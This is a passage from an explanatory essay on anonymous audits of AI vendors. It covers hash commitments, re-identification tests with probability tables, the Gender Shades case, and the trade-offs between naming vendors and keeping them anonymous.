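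Publishing a model's hash could identify the model, even though the hash contains no name. Anyone can download an open-weight model, compute its hash and look for a match. A closed model's hash would identify it once the vendor used the same hash to show customers that they were getting the audited model.

The auditor could avoid this by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a second hash computed from the first one and a long secret random number. Readers couldn't recover the inputs from it, but the key holder could later reveal both and prove which model was Model B. The measurement of the software would also have to stay private, since a stack that includes Google's Gemini libraries points to Google. A trusted third party could check the measurement and publish only the outcome. All the parts exist, but nobody seems to have tried this arrangement in an anonymous audit.

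### Which safeguard works against whom

The table shows how well each safeguard hides the vendors from each observer. An audited vendor already knows its own model, so its column instead shows whether the safeguard hides the audit's questions. A dash means the safeguard has little or no direct effect.

| Safeguard | Reader | Human rater | AI judge | Analyst | Audited vendor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
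| Random labels and a separate key holder | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | AISI uses codenames but gives no success rate |
| Gateway that passes only text | Partly | – | – | Partly | – | Proposal |
| Masked names and tools in logs | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | – | Masked airline conversations could still be linked |
| New code for every answer | – | Partly | Partly | – | – | Proposal |
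| Analysis computer that releases only approved totals | Partly | – | – | Partly | – | Enclave pilots controlled what left, but everyone knew the vendor |
| Trusted hardware | – | – | – | – | Mostly | Pilots hid the questions from Google |

None of these safeguards changes what a model tends to answer, so none hides the vendors completely. Rewriting the answers or publishing broader totals can hide more from readers, but either may damage the findings.

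### Trying to break the labels before release

An auditor can test how well the labels hide vendors' identities by asking an independent team to match each label to a vendor before publication. The auditor gives the team the draft report, access to the public models, and as much time and money as a determined reader might spend. The team should also see earlier editions of the report and any public statements about who took part. It assigns one vendor to each label, says how confident it is in each guess, and gives the guesses to the key holder in a sealed file. The key holder then compares them with the key. In his blinded test of ten models, Parikh also guessed before reading the key.

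If the draft contains no clues to the vendors' identities, a reader has a one in eight chance of guessing each of the eight labels correctly, so the expected number correct is 8 × 1/8 = 1. This expected number is the same for any number of vendors. The actual number varies by chance as follows.

| Correct guesses out of 8 | Probability if the draft reveals nothing |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63.2% |
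| At least 2 | 26.4% |
| At least 3 | 8.0% |
| At least 4 | 1.9% |

Four correct guesses are therefore strong evidence of a leak, but two are weak evidence on their own. The auditor should decide before the test how many correct guesses will count as a leak, because a borderline result of three would be easy to explain away afterwards.

One vendor can be identifiable even when the total is low. Suppose the draft clearly identifies one vendor and reveals nothing about the other seven. The team would get two right on average and would reach four only about 8% of the time, so the leak would usually go undetected with a limit of four. A correct guess that the team rated as certain therefore deserves attention whatever the total.

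Using several teams also helps rule out lucky guesses. If five teams guess independently and the draft reveals nothing, the chance that all five name the right vendor for a particular label is (1/8)⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. This calculation fails if the teams share a habit, such as assigning the vendors in alphabetical order, because they would then all be right or all be wrong. The auditor should therefore ask each team to explain its guesses.

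The test measures the risk from readers like the team, using the methods and models available that month. A vendor's employees know more, and someone may find a better method after the report is published. If the team identifies the vendor, the auditor can remove the revealing details and repeat the test, preferably with a new team that hasn't seen them. No auditor appears to have published such a test of its own anonymous report, although the test would probably cost much less than the audit.

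### What happened when an audit named companies

The best-known evidence for naming vendors comes from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of face-analysis software by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested how well services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could tell whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. The services did worst on women with darker skin. The researchers sent the companies a draft without company names in December 2017 and published the named results the following February.

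*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

This doesn't prove that naming caused the improvement. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. There was also no comparison group of companies given their results under anonymous labels. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, so the study probably had at least some influence. IBM had updated results ready around the time of the public release, so private notice may have been enough to start the work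 when the company knew that publicity would follow.

Naming also let outsiders follow a dispute about the results. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar test, while the follow-up audit found 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was more than 99% confident. A company behind an anonymous label couldn't publicly dispute its results without identifying itself.

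The improvements may have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's smallest gaps between groups were in gender classification, the task on which public audits had already tested them. Companies might likewise respond to a named audit of values by training their models to do well on questions like the published ones. That is a reason to change the questions between audits, but not much of a reason to hide the names, since a vendor that receives its own results privately can train its model the same way.

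### When access depends on confidentiality

The main argument for withholding names is that companies may otherwise refuse to take part. That risk matters little for an audit of public endpoints, which anyone can query, but much more when the auditor needs a company's logs, an unreleased model or a version without safeguards.

An audit can also withhold findings rather than the vendor's name. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses giving developers a limited right to redact reports, and possibly an exit clause that lets them block publication of the findings. The developer would still receive the full findings privately, and the public would still learn the assessment's purpose and dates. Readers may therefore know which company the evaluators examined but not what they found.

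Companies may remove findings that embarrass them. Limits proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would let a company remove security-sensitive or commercially sensitive information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends sending disputes about such removals to arbitration and giving outsiders a redacted or summarised report.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* predicts that these rights will make companies more willing to take part. The prediction is plausible, but it is based on argument rather than measurement, and it concerns control over findings more than the use of anonymous labels. An auditor could learn more by asking each company, before signing anything, whether it would accept a named report, a redacted one or only an anonymous one.

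### Labels that only some readers can decode

Anonymous labels may hide a vendor's identity from only some readers. A rival vendor probably already has detailed records of its competitors' models, and a researcher can build such records for a few dollars. A small shop owner choosing an assistant is unlikely to have or build them. If an audit finds that Model C often misleads customers, the rival may soon know who made it, while shop owners, who most need the warning, may keep using the model because they don't know it is Model C.

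Readers may also blame the wrong company, so the contract should allow the key holder to confirm publicly that a particular company did not make a particular model. But each denial makes the remaining vendors easier to identify, so the auditor can issue only a few before the labels stop protecting anyone.

If the independent team matches most of the labels to vendors, keeping the labels is therefore the worst choice. The auditor should either name the vendors or replace the separate rows with averages. Naming is usually better when the models are on public sale, the evidence is strong enough to withstand a challenge, and customers could act on the results. Averages are better when the report is about general trends, or when a separate row would show attackers which product's safeguards to try first. If a company will give access only in confidence, the auditor can send it the detailed findings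 privately and publish only what the contract allows.

An audit can name vendors and still use blind scoring. The key holder can keep the names from raters and analysts until the scores are final, then release them for the report. The vendors should see their results before the public does, so that they can correct mistakes and start on repairs. *Gender Shades* gave the companies about seven weeks' notice.
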